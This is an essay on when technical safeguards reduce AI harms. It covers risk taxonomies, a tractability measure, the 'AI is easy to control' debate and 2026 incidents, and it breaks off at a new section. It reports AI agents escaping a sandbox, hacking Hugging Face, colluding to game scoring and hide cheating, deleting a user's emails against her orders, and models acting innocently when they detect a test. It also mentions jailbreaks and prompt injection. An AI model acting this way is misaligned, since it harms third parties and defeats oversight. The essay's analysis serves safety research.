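# What makes a harm tractable to technical intervention in AI systems

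## Harms, their causes and the technical means against them

In AI safety, a technical intervention is a change to an AI system, or to the technology around it, that is meant to reduce a harm. A developer might retrain a model, put a filter in front of it, withdraw its permission to delete files, or ask its users to prove who they are. Laws, norms and institutions also reduce harm, by other means. Changing the system greatly reduces some harms involving AI but hardly affects others, and a government that relies on a filter when it needs fraud investigators will discover the mistake late.

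The same chatbot could cause two different harms. A parent asks how much of a medicine to give a feverish child, and the chatbot gives a dose that appears in no medical reference. A fraudster has it write polite letters to pensioners about a tax debt that does not exist. Both cases are plausible. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported events, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 11 of them under a heading that includes dangerous advice from chatbots, and 27 under scams and impersonation. Another entry records Google's allegation that Outsider Enterprise used Google's Gemini model to build phishing sites (fake web pages that collect passwords or card details) for text-message scams.

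An engineer can do a lot to keep a chatbot from giving a parent the wrong drug dose. The correct dose is in a published drug reference, so the engineer can test the chatbot on thousands of dosing questions, measure how often it is wrong, retrain it, and give it access to the reference. The parent also wants the right number and won't keep rewording the question to get a wrong one. Almost none of this helps with fraudulent debt letters, which read like any creditor's letter. They are fraudulent because nobody owes the money, and the chatbot has no way to check that. If it declines to write them, the fraudster can describe the job differently, use another chatbot, or write the letters by hand.

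The fraudulent letters and the wrong dose differ in three ways. Only the letters involve someone who intends harm, only the dose can be checked against a correct answer, and the fraudster has other tools available. Any of these differences might explain why technical measures work against the wrong dose but not the letters, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

### Harm as the end of a chain

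A harm is the loss of money, health, liberty or life at the end of a chain of causes. In the dose example, the chain might start with training data that covers little children's medicine. It then runs through a model that has learned to produce a fluent number anyway, a product with no drug reference, and a parent who trusts the answer. In the fraud example, the chain starts with a person's intention and runs through the request, the letter, the post, the victim's belief and the bank transfer.

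An output is therefore not yet a harm, because the parent may still check the wrong number against the packet and the pensioner may throw the false letter away. The AI company can also influence more of one chain than the other. It controls nearly everything that happens before the parent reads the answer, but in the fraud it sees only the request and the letter. The bank sees neither, but could still stop the transfer.

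### Four areas of risk

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, sorts these chains into four areas. It focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that match the top one percent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, but Shah and colleagues note that the areas apply to harms from AI in general.

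- Misuse: a person deliberately uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. Their example is a hacker who gets help with an attack on critical infrastructure. The fraudster's letters belong here.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. It might, for instance, give confident answers that survive the scrutiny of human overseers although it knows the answers are wrong.
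- Mistakes: the system produces a short run of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would. An agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: the harm comes out of many people, organisations or AI systems interacting, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the kind of remedy they need. They ask which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defending against a hostile user is very different from defending against a hostile AI. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. Mistakes have no adversary and come from the complexity of the world, while structural risks come from incentives and culture. Stamos (2026) draws nearly the same lines in *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture that sorts AI safety problems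 by who causes the harm: the system itself, the system unintentionally, a human who uses it as a tool, or nobody in particular, as when many people lose their jobs because of widespread adoption.

This scheme depends heavily on the word "knowingly", which Shah and colleagues use very broadly. It covers a model with a learned "instinctive" bias, a model that training has led to honestly believe that some harmful action is good, and harm that the model makes no attempt to hide. A parent could not tell whether the invented dose was a mistake or misalignment, because the difference lies inside the model. The dose is a mistake if nothing inside the model marks the number as made up, and misalignment if the model has learned to bluff and something in its internal workings registers the bluff.

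The areas are also neither exclusive nor exhaustive, as Shah and colleagues say. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) out of the company, which would be both misuse and misalignment. Real cases also combine causes. Atherton lists a petition to a Brazilian labour court with hidden text reportedly meant to manipulate an AI system called Galileu. This is a prompt injection, which works only if an attacker plants instructions and the system follows them.

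The paper fully covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues do not treat mistakes in full because, they argue, standard safety engineering such as testing can drastically reduce risk where there is no adversary, and should work as well on AI errors as it has on human ones. They name four measures: more capable systems, no deployment where the stakes are extreme, "shields" that verify the safety of an action, and release in stages. They leave out structural risks because these form a much larger category, each risk often needs its own approach, and an AI developer is badly placed to supply the new norms or institutions that many of them require. They still see some use for technical work on structural risks, because methods that can align a model to any chosen target would give regulators a tool for regulation.

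Shah and colleagues set aside one area because engineering will probably cope with it and the other because engineering mostly cannot. This amounts to a rough ranking by how well technical means work, although they do not present it as one. Their subject is harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, and they concede that the good record on human mistakes partly reflects how high that threshold is. A wrong dose for one child falls far below it. Nothing in their argument suggests that such errors are rare, but it does suggest that they are fixable, because nobody is working against the engineer.

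### What the literature blames

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) sorted causes on a much larger scale. *The AI Risk Repository* lists 1,725 risks extracted from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, 1,480 of which had enough detail to classify by cause. Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human's or an AI system's decision or action causes the risk, with "other" for interaction between them and for unclear cases. Intent is whether the outcome was an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

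Under this scheme, the fraudster's letters are human, intentional and post-deployment, and the invented dose is AI, unintentional and post-deployment. DeepMind's areas roughly match these categories, with misuse as "human, intentional", misalignment as "AI, intentional" and mistakes as "AI, unintentional". The match is imperfect, since Shah and colleagues would count a model's instinctive bias as knowing, while Slattery and colleagues would quite possibly count it as unintentional. DeepMind's areas also don't distinguish harms by timing.

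In the newest version of the repository, from March 2026, the frameworks attribute 42% of the coded risks to AI systems and 38% to humans, with 21% in the "other" category (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional causes each account for 35%. About 62% of the risks arise after deployment and 13% before it.

These figures count entries in a literature, so they don't show that machines now do slightly more damage than people. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) explains that the total grew by about 200 risk categories in December 2025 because the team had added nine more frameworks. A topic that many writers cover produces many entries. The average framework covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains, and only 7% of frameworks mention risks from several AI systems interacting. Slattery and colleagues say that they could not capture likelihood or severity, and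 that classifying causes as either human or AI simplifies risks that often arise from interaction between the two.

Counting events instead would be of limited help. Atherton warns that the groupings in the incident database do not measure how often harms occur. For example, one large cluster, from Kosovo, exists because the database's editor searched local news there.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address risks from human decisions with training requirements, and risks from AI actions with technical standards. This assumes that the origin of a harm determines its remedy, which needs testing before anyone bases policy on it. The examples of the dose and the letters seem to support the assumption, but developers already use a good deal of technology against human malice, and some errors that no human intended have proved hard to fix.

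### Where engineers can intervene

A safeguard is a technical intervention in place on a system. Engineers can put one at any of six layers, which roughly follow the causal chain from its beginning.

1. Training data. Developers run classifiers (programs that sort material into categories) over the text they collect and remove what they do not want the model to learn. Stamos names child sexual abuse material, hate content and material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For the dose, the useful step is the opposite one of adding good sources. For the letters nothing at this layer helps, because a model that can write a letter can write a false one.
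2. Model training. After the model has learned from its data, developers train it further to decline harmful requests. Shah and colleagues call this safety post-training. The same stage can teach a model to send a worried parent to a pharmacist.
3. Input and output filters. A separate program inspects what goes into the model or comes out of it and blocks what a policy forbids. Such a safeguard is a guardrail. Stamos gives Meta's Llama Guard as an example.
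4. Action monitors and permissions. Many AI systems now act as agents: they send mail, run code and move money. An action monitor watches what a running system does and can stop an action before it takes effect, as the shields of Shah and colleagues do, while permissions fix in advance what the system may touch. Atherton lists an agent that reportedly tried to delete its user's emails despite her commands to stop, which is the sort of event this layer exists for.
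5. Account checks. A company can reserve a dangerous capability for users it has vetted, or restrict an account that keeps setting off its monitors, two measures that Shah and colleagues propose. An account that turns out four hundred near-identical tax demands in an afternoon might show up here even though each letter looks innocent.
6. Outside infrastructure. Engineers can also harden what an attacker would strike. Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to patch weaknesses in critical infrastructure quickly, so that a hacker who does get help from a model finds less to break. For the pensioner, the equivalent is a bank that holds an unusual transfer.

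Not all six can be used on every model. Stamos compares closed models with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The maker of a closed model has training, filters, monitoring and rate limits on its own servers, and can repair a fault for all users at once. An open-weight model is released with only its training to protect it. Anyone who downloads it can remove that training, and the maker cannot patch the copies.

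People also attack safeguards that are still in place. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. One example is a request for a forbidden recipe disguised as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden request.

Safeguards also harm legitimate users through false positives, which are legitimate requests or actions that a safeguard blocks or flags. These are hard to avoid when a request is dual-use, meaning that the same words can serve a legitimate or a harmful end. For example, a tax adviser who wants a firm reminder for a client who really owes money will ask for almost the same letter as a fraudster would. According to Stamos, both Anthropic and Google DeepMind loosened restrictions on weapons-related topics after finding that the restrictions blocked legitimate use. Safeguards also cost money to run. Stamos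 says that OpenAI devotes up to 16% of computing power to a safety model that runs alongside its products.

A long list of safeguards is little evidence that they reduce harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which catalogues mitigations, instructs AI assistants that consult its data to distinguish mitigation actions from evidence that those actions work.

### A working measure of tractability

What would such evidence have to show? The following definition is a working one, made for comparing harms with each other and not taken from the literature. A harm is tractable if a technical intervention reduces it substantially, after people and systems have adapted to the intervention, at an acceptable cost to legitimate use. In symbols:

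T = 1 − H1/H0

H0 is the expected harm without the safeguard, and H1 is the expected harm with it, once everyone has had time to adjust. T is 1 if the harm disappears, 0 if nothing changes, and negative if the safeguard makes matters worse. A second figure, reported alongside T, is the share of legitimate use that the safeguard blocks. Combining the two into one number would require deciding how to weigh, for example, defrauding a pensioner against inconveniencing a tax adviser, and people will disagree about that. Leaving out the second figure would be worse, because a company could then get a T of 1 for its chatbot's invented doses by switching the chatbot off, even though this would also block all legitimate use.

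Suppose, with invented figures, that a ring of fraudsters uses a chatbot to help take £1,000,000 a year from its victims. The developer installs a filter, which in its first week stops the letters that account for £800,000 of this, so T appears to be 0.8. Over the next six months the ring finds wordings that pass the filter, and £300,000 of the losses return. Part of the ring switches to an open-weight model on its own computers, an effect called displacement, which brings back another £200,000. H1 is now £200,000 + £300,000 + £200,000 = £700,000, and T is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the developer had counted only the losses that pass through its own chatbot, it would have treated the displaced £200,000 as prevented, and T would have come out at 0.5. The filter also blocks 10,000 of the 500,000 honest letters about debts that people ask for in a year, or 2%.

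The same arithmetic applies to the dose. If a check against a drug reference catches nine in ten harmful errors, T is 0.9 in the first week and still about 0.9 six months later, because no parent is trying to get past the check.

Real values of H0 and H1 are much harder to obtain. Developers can have a red team, a group of testers who act as attackers, try to get harmful help from a protected model. Shah and colleagues recommend giving these testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because a real attacker may put in far more effort. This measures how difficult the dangerous capability is to reach. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that estimating overall risk from that measure needs more research, and this is the step from a blocking rate to H1.

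Researchers can also ask experts to estimate both quantities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, who gave their judgments over several rounds. According to MIT Sloan, MIT's business school, the experts judged each risk for 2025 to 2030 under business as usual and under "pragmatic mitigation", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. These judgments come close to H0 and H1. But pragmatic mitigation includes government action such as laws, so the gap between the scenarios reflects how much efforts of all kinds would reduce a harm and could overstate what technical measures would achieve.

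People can disagree about the size of a harm even after it has happened. In a pilot for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of ten incidents and rated the severity of each across ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ten incidents is a tiny sample, but the result is a reason for caution about quoting T to two decimal places. For most harms, T is suitable only for a rough ranking.

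A value of T also applies to only one harm, and a change to a system that reduces one harm can increase another. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, distinguish harms that come from an AI system's incompetence from harms that come from competence pointed in the wrong direction. Work that stops a chatbot inventing facts reduces harms from incompetence, including the false dose. But it also makes the system more competent, so researchers who fear that a capable system might one day escape human control may object to it unless it comes with specific countermeasures. Jha and colleagues argue this conceptually and don't measure the effect, so its size is unknown. Their argument is still a good reason never to speak of the tractability of "AI risk" as a whole.

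Tractability is distinct from severity, because T is a ratio and the size of the harm cancels out. A harm that costs £100 million leaves £10 million of damage when T is 0.9, while one that costs £1 million leaves £900,000 when T is 0.1. The more tractable harm is still by far the bigger problem after the intervention, and may well deserve the next pound spent.

A harm's likelihood is also separate from its tractability, so a rare catastrophe may be tractable or not. Expected harm is an event's probability multiplied by its severity, and a safeguard that halves either one scores 0.5. Rarity does affect how much anyone can know about a harm, since developers have to prepare for severe harms before clear evidence of them exists, which Shah and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. For such harms H0 is a forecast, and all of the forecast's uncertainty carries over to T.

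A high T does not guarantee that the remaining harm is acceptable. At a T of 0.95, a twentieth of the expected harm remains, which is acceptable for misquoted train times but perhaps intolerable for help with a pathogen. Shah and colleagues want developers to argue that their safeguards reduce the risk to an adequate level, not to zero. How low that level must be depends on the harm.

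## Are AI systems easier to control than malicious people?

If the origin of a harm determines how well technical measures work against it, the harms that AI systems cause by themselves should be easier to address than those caused by malicious people. A developer can retrain a chatbot that invents drug doses but can't retrain a fraudster. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argued along these lines in *AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse* (2023). He compared the methods people use to control each other with their AI equivalents and found the AI version stronger every time. That year, he and Nora Belrose made a similar case in the essay *AI is easy to control*, which put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1%.

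Pope and Belrose were concerned with AI takeover, not children's medicine, but their premises apply to any AI-caused harm. By this I mean harm whose immediate source is the system's own behaviour, whether through a mistake or through misalignment. Critics attacked the essay almost immediately. Three years later, we can test its premises better than either side could then.

### Control over what a model sees and learns

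Pope uses "prompting" broadly to mean influencing others by changing what they see and hear, including through offers of trade, threats and logical arguments. A detective gets one interview with a suspect, who will remember it and may bring a lawyer. A developer, by contrast, decides everything a model receives, can try ten thousand prompts without earlier attempts affecting later ones, and can often use the model's internals to compute which prompt will work best. The developer can also lie to the model without consequences.

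Testing an AI is less useful if the model can tell a test from a real situation. Nate Soares wrote in *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* (2023) that he expected a capable AI to find many ways of distinguishing a simulated opportunity from a real one. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the race towards superintelligent AI. MIRI's *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* (2026), a memo that collects failures of control, cites some evidence for his view from an experiment by Schoen and colleagues (2025). The models recognised that they were in a test and behaved innocently, passing tests that they would otherwise have failed.

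A chatbot that gives the wrong dose because it never learned the correct one will also get it wrong in a test, even if it recognises the test. The objection that a system might behave better when tested therefore hardly matters for this kind of error. It applies to misalignment, where the system already knows enough to behave well under observation and differently elsewhere.

Training gives developers a second advantage over parents, schools and governments. A parent controls only a small part of a child's experience and can't choose what the child's brain will register as a reward. A developer chooses all of the training data, decides what reward each action earns, and can test the result in millions of situations. The main tool is gradient descent. For each weight w in the model, software computes how a small change in w would affect L, a score for how bad the model's outputs are on the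 training examples. It then moves w slightly in the direction that lowers L:

w(new) = w(old) − η × ∂L/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the step size. The update adjusts billions of weights at once, and parents have no comparable tool. Pope and Belrose concluded that a model could hardly keep a secret plan to kill people through this process, because gradient descent would take apart the circuitry that held the plan and reuse it for something that improved the score.

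Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubted this in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He pointed out that people can keep a secret desire for years while their brains go on learning. Belrose answered that she saw no reason to expect the human reward system to erase every secret desire, and that for all anyone knows, it is editing them anyway.

A more basic limit is that the formula only lowers L. If L measures whether human graders liked an answer, training favours answers that graders like, including wrong ones that sound right. Soares put this worry in terms of motives. He argued that an AI will easily work out what people want, but that this doesn't make it care, and that motives that match the developer's wishes in narrow training conditions may stop matching them when conditions change. Pope replied that Soares had misread the essay. He said that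 he and Belrose were claiming that human values are easy for a model to learn and to connect to its decisions, so a model would adopt them before it became capable of destroying civilisation.

Neither of them had an experiment that could settle this. The answer matters little for the chatbot's doses, because an engineer can compute L by checking each answer against a drug reference, but it matters a great deal for a system whose work is harder to check.

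### Access without understanding

Developers can also change a model's internal computations while it runs. Pope compared this to an employer putting electrodes into an employee's reward centres, which would be a crime, whereas doing the equivalent to an AI is routine. The closest legal method he could think of for people was getting someone drunk to make them more agreeable.

Soares replied that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights and understanding what goes on in them. He also expected that researchers who closed it would learn how to make models more capable before they learned how to make them safe. Byrnes tried to state what both camps should accept. If a language model (the kind of text-predicting system behind a chatbot) reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana", whereas the designers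 of an aeroplane that tends to pitch left in thin air could explain that fairly quickly. But anyone who trains a language model can view and adjust every weight, and nobody can do the equivalent even with a mouse's brain.

Pope replied that the argument never depended on understanding the model. When he and Belrose called AIs "white boxes", they meant that gradient descent works directly on the weights, and that this gives better control than rewards and punishments applied from outside, even if the person running it doesn't know how the model works. He is right that a developer can correct a behaviour without an explanation of it, but the developer then doesn't know how widely the correction applies.

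MIRI's main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated, and in July 2025 it began calling itself "MechaHitler" and making antisemitic remarks. Musk tried changing the instructions, without success, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. xAI eventually instructed Grok not to look up what Musk, xAI or Grok itself had said about controversial topics. MIRI describes this as trial and error, in which developers patch local faults with little insight into their cause. The memo argues for one side and includes no successful repairs, so it can't be used to estimate how often patches fail, but it does show that a company with complete access to a model's weights may still be guessing at how to fix the model's behavior.

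### Repetition, copies and the law

Pope argues that research on controlling AI should also progress faster than research on controlling people. After an experiment, a researcher can restore a model to exactly its earlier state and try something else. Human subjects remember the first experiment, cost more, and have legal rights. Pope also observes that spending $50 million to control one person perfectly would be a poor investment, but spending it to control one AI perfectly would be well worth it, because the developer could run a million copies of the result at a cost of $50 each for the control work.

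Byrnes objected that this describes today's language models, whose weights stay fixed while they work. He expects future systems to learn continually, as brains do. Even reading a newspaper would change such a system, which would call earlier experiments on it into question. He asked Pope and Belrose to agree in advance to disavow the essay if powerful AI turned out to be trained in a substantially different way. Belrose refused. She said the argument holds wherever developers optimise the weights directly, and that they can test continual learning by letting copies of a system learn in different environments and observing the results. She conceded that continual learning is less stable, but said that instability damages a system's abilities as well as its alignment. She wanted a specific reason to think that alignment would suffer more and that nobody would notice.

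Pope's cost comparison leaves out a drawback of copying. Every copy of a model has the same faults, so an error that would be limited to one person in a human workforce affects every AI worker. The developer of a closed model can also repair every copy, but only after finding the fault.

The absence of a legal bar allows developers to control their systems but doesn't oblige them to. This is where Byrnes disagreed most strongly. He wrote that even if there were an easy technical solution, not everyone would use it. Somebody would build an AI that single-mindedly pursues an outcome because they want to make money, win a war or impress investors. Others would forgo the solution because they think it wrong to make AIs that have no aspirations of their own, or just to see what happens. He expected out-of-control systems to exist alongside supervised ones, and leaned towards pessimism about the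 result.

Belrose replied that good people have kept dangerous people more or less under control for millennia, and that good AIs should be able to do the same with rogue ones. She added that the 1% figure left out misuse. History is less reassuring than she suggested, because it includes slavery and conquest on a vast scale, often organised by the people who were supposed to be in control. Byrnes also usefully shifts the discussion to a different danger. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI can be controlled, and worries instead about the people who decide whether to control it.

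### What restrains a fraudster

People are easier to control than AI systems in some ways, which Pope's comparison mostly leaves out. Police can arrest a fraudster who writes to pensioners, and a court can seize his money. He may want to protect his reputation, and his accomplices might inform on him. He has to sleep, and without help he can write only so many letters in a day. Much of this can deter him before he does anything, because he can foresee consequences such as prison.

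A model has no obvious equivalent of the deterrents that work on people. A company can shut down an instance that misbehaves, but it is unclear whether that prospect deters the next one, and there may be a thousand more running. In a later essay, *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes connects the human case with social instincts, because people's brains treat the approval of others as a reward, somewhat as they treat food when hungry. He lists the belief that norms and institutions mostly enforce themselves among the intuitions people bring to AI. Norms can rely on that social instinct in people, but nobody has yet shown that they can rely on anything similar in a model.

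How hard it is to control malicious people depends on who is trying. A society restrains most would-be fraudsters most of the time through police, banks, employers and neighbours. An AI company has none of these. Pope's comparison is most convincing from the company's position, because it has every available means of controlling its model and very few ways to control its customers.

### Who controls a jailbroken model

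However, the fraudster also uses the company's model and can steer it too. Pope considered jailbreaks as a possible counterexample to his claim. Suppose a developer trains a model never to insult people, and a user finds a prompt that makes it produce insults. The developer retrains the model, the user finds another prompt, and at each stage the model behaves according to whichever technique someone applied last. Pope concluded that the model is under control throughout, by different people at different times, so jailbreaks don't show that AIs are inherently hard to control.

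This is correct but incomplete, and it helps distinguish misuse from misalignment. A jailbroken chatbot that writes a fraudulent letter has no purposes of its own and is doing what somebody asked.

A developer who trains a model never to insult people wants it not to insult them whatever anyone types. If a stranger can undo that with a paragraph of text, the developer has failed, however well the model obeys the stranger. Users also write their prompts after the model has been trained and released, so if the latest technique wins, it will usually be the user's. Researchers can measure how long safeguards hold out against such prompts, and the results vary a good deal between kinds of request.

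"Easy to control" can mean that a system responds precisely to whoever is steering it, or that it keeps to its developer's intentions while others try to steer it elsewhere. Pope's premises support the claim in the first sense. That kind of control is enough to fix a wrong dose, because the parent and the developer want the same number. Stopping the fraudulent letters requires the second kind, and a highly steerable model could even make that problem worse.

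### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that reducing the risk of either misaligned AGI or misused AGI seems to increase the risk of the other. It defines AGI as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity, a more demanding definition than Google DeepMind's. A misaligned AGI might try to seize power, since power helps with almost any goal. An aligned AGI would do what its operators wanted, and some operators want terrible things. A would-be dictator could do little with an AGI that ignored his instructions.

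They deny that this is true by definition. They analyse alignment as a match between the AI's goals and the goals of some group of people. Anyone in the group can use the system against those outside it, whose interests don't count. If the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, nobody is left outside to be harmed. Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned enough not to seize power but not enough to carry out somebody's long, elaborate plan. It might also match its operators' current goals but not adapt when those goals change, which would make it less useful to someone planning to misuse it but more likely to drift out of control.

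Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that the tradeoff probably exists with the methods developers use, even if it is absent in principle. In one widely used method, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer, usually aiming to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to anyone, including someone who wants dangerous information. Harmlessness training makes it less useful to that person, but a small amount of further training can overwrite it. In another method, representation engineering, a developer inserts patterns into the model's internal activity, which can make it more honest, for instance, but also less honest. Bai and colleagues, who introduced a method in which an AI provides the feedback in place of people, acknowledged that it could make harmful systems easier to train.

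How someone can exploit this depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can type into a chatbot can attempt a jailbreak. Retraining the model requires at least a service that lets customers do so, and inserting patterns into its activity requires the weights, which normally only the developer has. Publishing the weights makes all of these methods available to everyone. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also take seriously the danger from developers, because they have the most complete control and a government or an employer could coerce them.

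T, the measure of tractability used for the dose and the letters, is negative when an intervention increases harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer trains a model to follow instructions more exactly. Yearly losses from the model's own errors fall from £500,000 to £200,000, so T is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Fraudsters also get better letters, and losses from fraud rise from £1,000,000 to £1,200,000, so T is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. Overall, the training prevents £100,000 of harm. Whether the training reduces total harm depends on how much misuse there already was. If losses from fraud had started at £2,000,000, the same T of −0.2 would have added £400,000, and the training would have done more harm than good.

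No one has measured these quantities for real techniques. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion speculative, and say only that a milder version of the tradeoff might exist for current systems. Their argument is strongest for dual-use skills such as writing a firm letter, and weak for drug doses, where a correct answer helps almost nobody do harm.

They also see ways around the tradeoff. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when inputs are strange or hostile, which is the kind of control that Pope's argument leaves out. It makes jailbreaks harder without making the model more responsive to its user. A possible drawback is that a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect. For social measures, they suggest mandatory third-party risk assessments and rules that require companies to know who their customers are. They expect such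 measures usually to reduce both dangers, or at least not to reduce one by increasing the other, and give that as a reason to put more weight on them than on narrow technical fixes.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Pope expected control to keep improving. He wrote in 2023 that each of OpenAI's assistant models up to GPT-4 had been more robustly aligned than the last, and that he saw no strong reason for the trend to reverse suddenly. A series of incidents in 2026 were a harder test of his premises, because they happened inside the laboratories, where developers have every advantage he described.

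In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off certain safeguards to measure their true capabilities. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An unreleased OpenAI research model accounted for much of the activity.

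The intrusion into Hugging Face followed earlier warning signs. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they had compromised an internal system and caused an outage. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July, or more than two a minute on average. The activity inside Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the last of those actions, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out.

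OpenAI could stop agents running on its own machines as soon as it knew what they were doing, which is easier than stopping a human intruder. But in this case the agents had finished before anyone tried to stop them, and OpenAI could not reverse what they had done elsewhere. They had opened five customer datasets at Hugging Face and used the credentials of other third parties, which OpenAI identified later. Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and packages.

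Accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face still differ, even though OpenAI had complete access to the models and the agents left a long record. Hugging Face's investigators thought the agent was looking for the test's reference solutions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents had worked together to manipulate the scoring, according to Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026). METR estimated that about 1,200 agents, originally separate, had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. It warned that the logs were enormous and incomplete, and that it had used AI agents to help read them. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* (2026), which relays reporting by Fortune, gives a third motive, that the agents were trying to hide their cheating. All three could be partly true. According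 to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* (2026), the company initially understood the incident mainly as a security problem and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

One likely contributor was simple, and it concerns the lever that Pope trusted most. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors examined the scoring of the July test. As Financiarul reports, they found that an agent unable to solve a task got the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or someone caught it cheating. Let a pass be worth 1 and a fail 0, let p be the chance that cheating goes undetected, and let c be an extra penalty for getting caught. Cheating then has an expected score of

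p × 1 − (1 − p) × c

and admitting defeat scores 0. With c at 0, as in the July test, cheating is the better choice whenever p is above 0. To remove the advantage, c must be at least p/(1 − p). If monitors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty of about 0.11 is enough. If they catch one in ten, the penalty has to be 9. This is the ordinary arithmetic of deterrence, and a developer can set c to any number it likes, which no legislature can do with prison sentences. It can't simply set p, which depends on what its monitors notice. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also points to difficult tasks that left the agents no safe way out.

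The habits a model learns are hard to notice at the scale on which laboratories now train. Financiarul reports that companies run tens of thousands of such exercises at once and leave much of the monitoring to other AI models, so people may watch the scores rise without seeing what habits produce them. Those habits can also spread to new situations. In a separate experiment, Anthropic repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes in its tasks, and the model became more willing to break rules in new simulations. In one of them, it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. Pope was right that developers can decide exactly what to reward, but they don't always know which behaviors earned the reward.

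One point in favour of his view is that the July test did not use the best available safeguards. OpenAI had deliberately turned some off, and it says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. That claim is plausible, though it is the company's own judgment, made afterwards. This account also fits Byrnes's objection fairly well, because the means of control existed and the people in charge had a reason not to use them.

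When a monitoring system can only raise an alarm, stopping the AI depends on how quickly a person responds, as a later episode shows. On 20 September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, an agent in a training run allegedly left its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. The allegation comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed on 16 November, and no court has tested it. According to IBTimes UK's summary of the complaint, OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes, but the run had no automatic stop and continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. An action monitor that could block the connection would have prevented the contact without waiting for a reviewer.

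According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these cases public, as SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026) also reports. Not necessarily all of the cases were successful attacks, but the complaint mentions the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites among those affected. Fortune counted more than 100 incidents across leading laboratories, some involving the websites of American government agencies. Calculating a failure rate from these counts would also require knowing how many tests ran without trouble. OpenAI says that it has since isolated its test environments further, restricted network access and increased monitoring.

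California is suing two OpenAI entities and seeking an injunction and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each. The agents can't pay or fear a fine, so penalties can influence their behavior only by deterring the company, which decides how many safeguards to leave on during a test.

At the end of September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, and that autumn it also suspended training of its most advanced systems, Financiarul reports. OpenAI acted before the public had the model and could halt everything at once because it held the only copies. Nobody has that kind of control over a fraudster. But developers withhold a model when they can't steer it well enough to sell it, and doing so blocks all legitimate use along with the harm. It also doesn't bind other companies or recall models that people have already downloaded.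 And it doesn't limit what the model might do inside the company. The model behind much of the July attack had never been released, so for that danger the suspension of training matters more than the cancelled launch, as long as the suspension lasts.

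## Whether the harm can be defined exactly enough for a machine to enforce

A developer who controls every part of a model still has to decide what its safeguards should stop and express that in a form software can check. A new employee would understand "don't help fraudsters", but a filter has to compute an answer from the text it receives. For some harms, an engineer can quickly write an exact rule. For others, mathematicians have proved that no program can apply the rule without errors. Other rules are easy to compute, but people can't agree on whether they are the right ones.

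### A policy as a set

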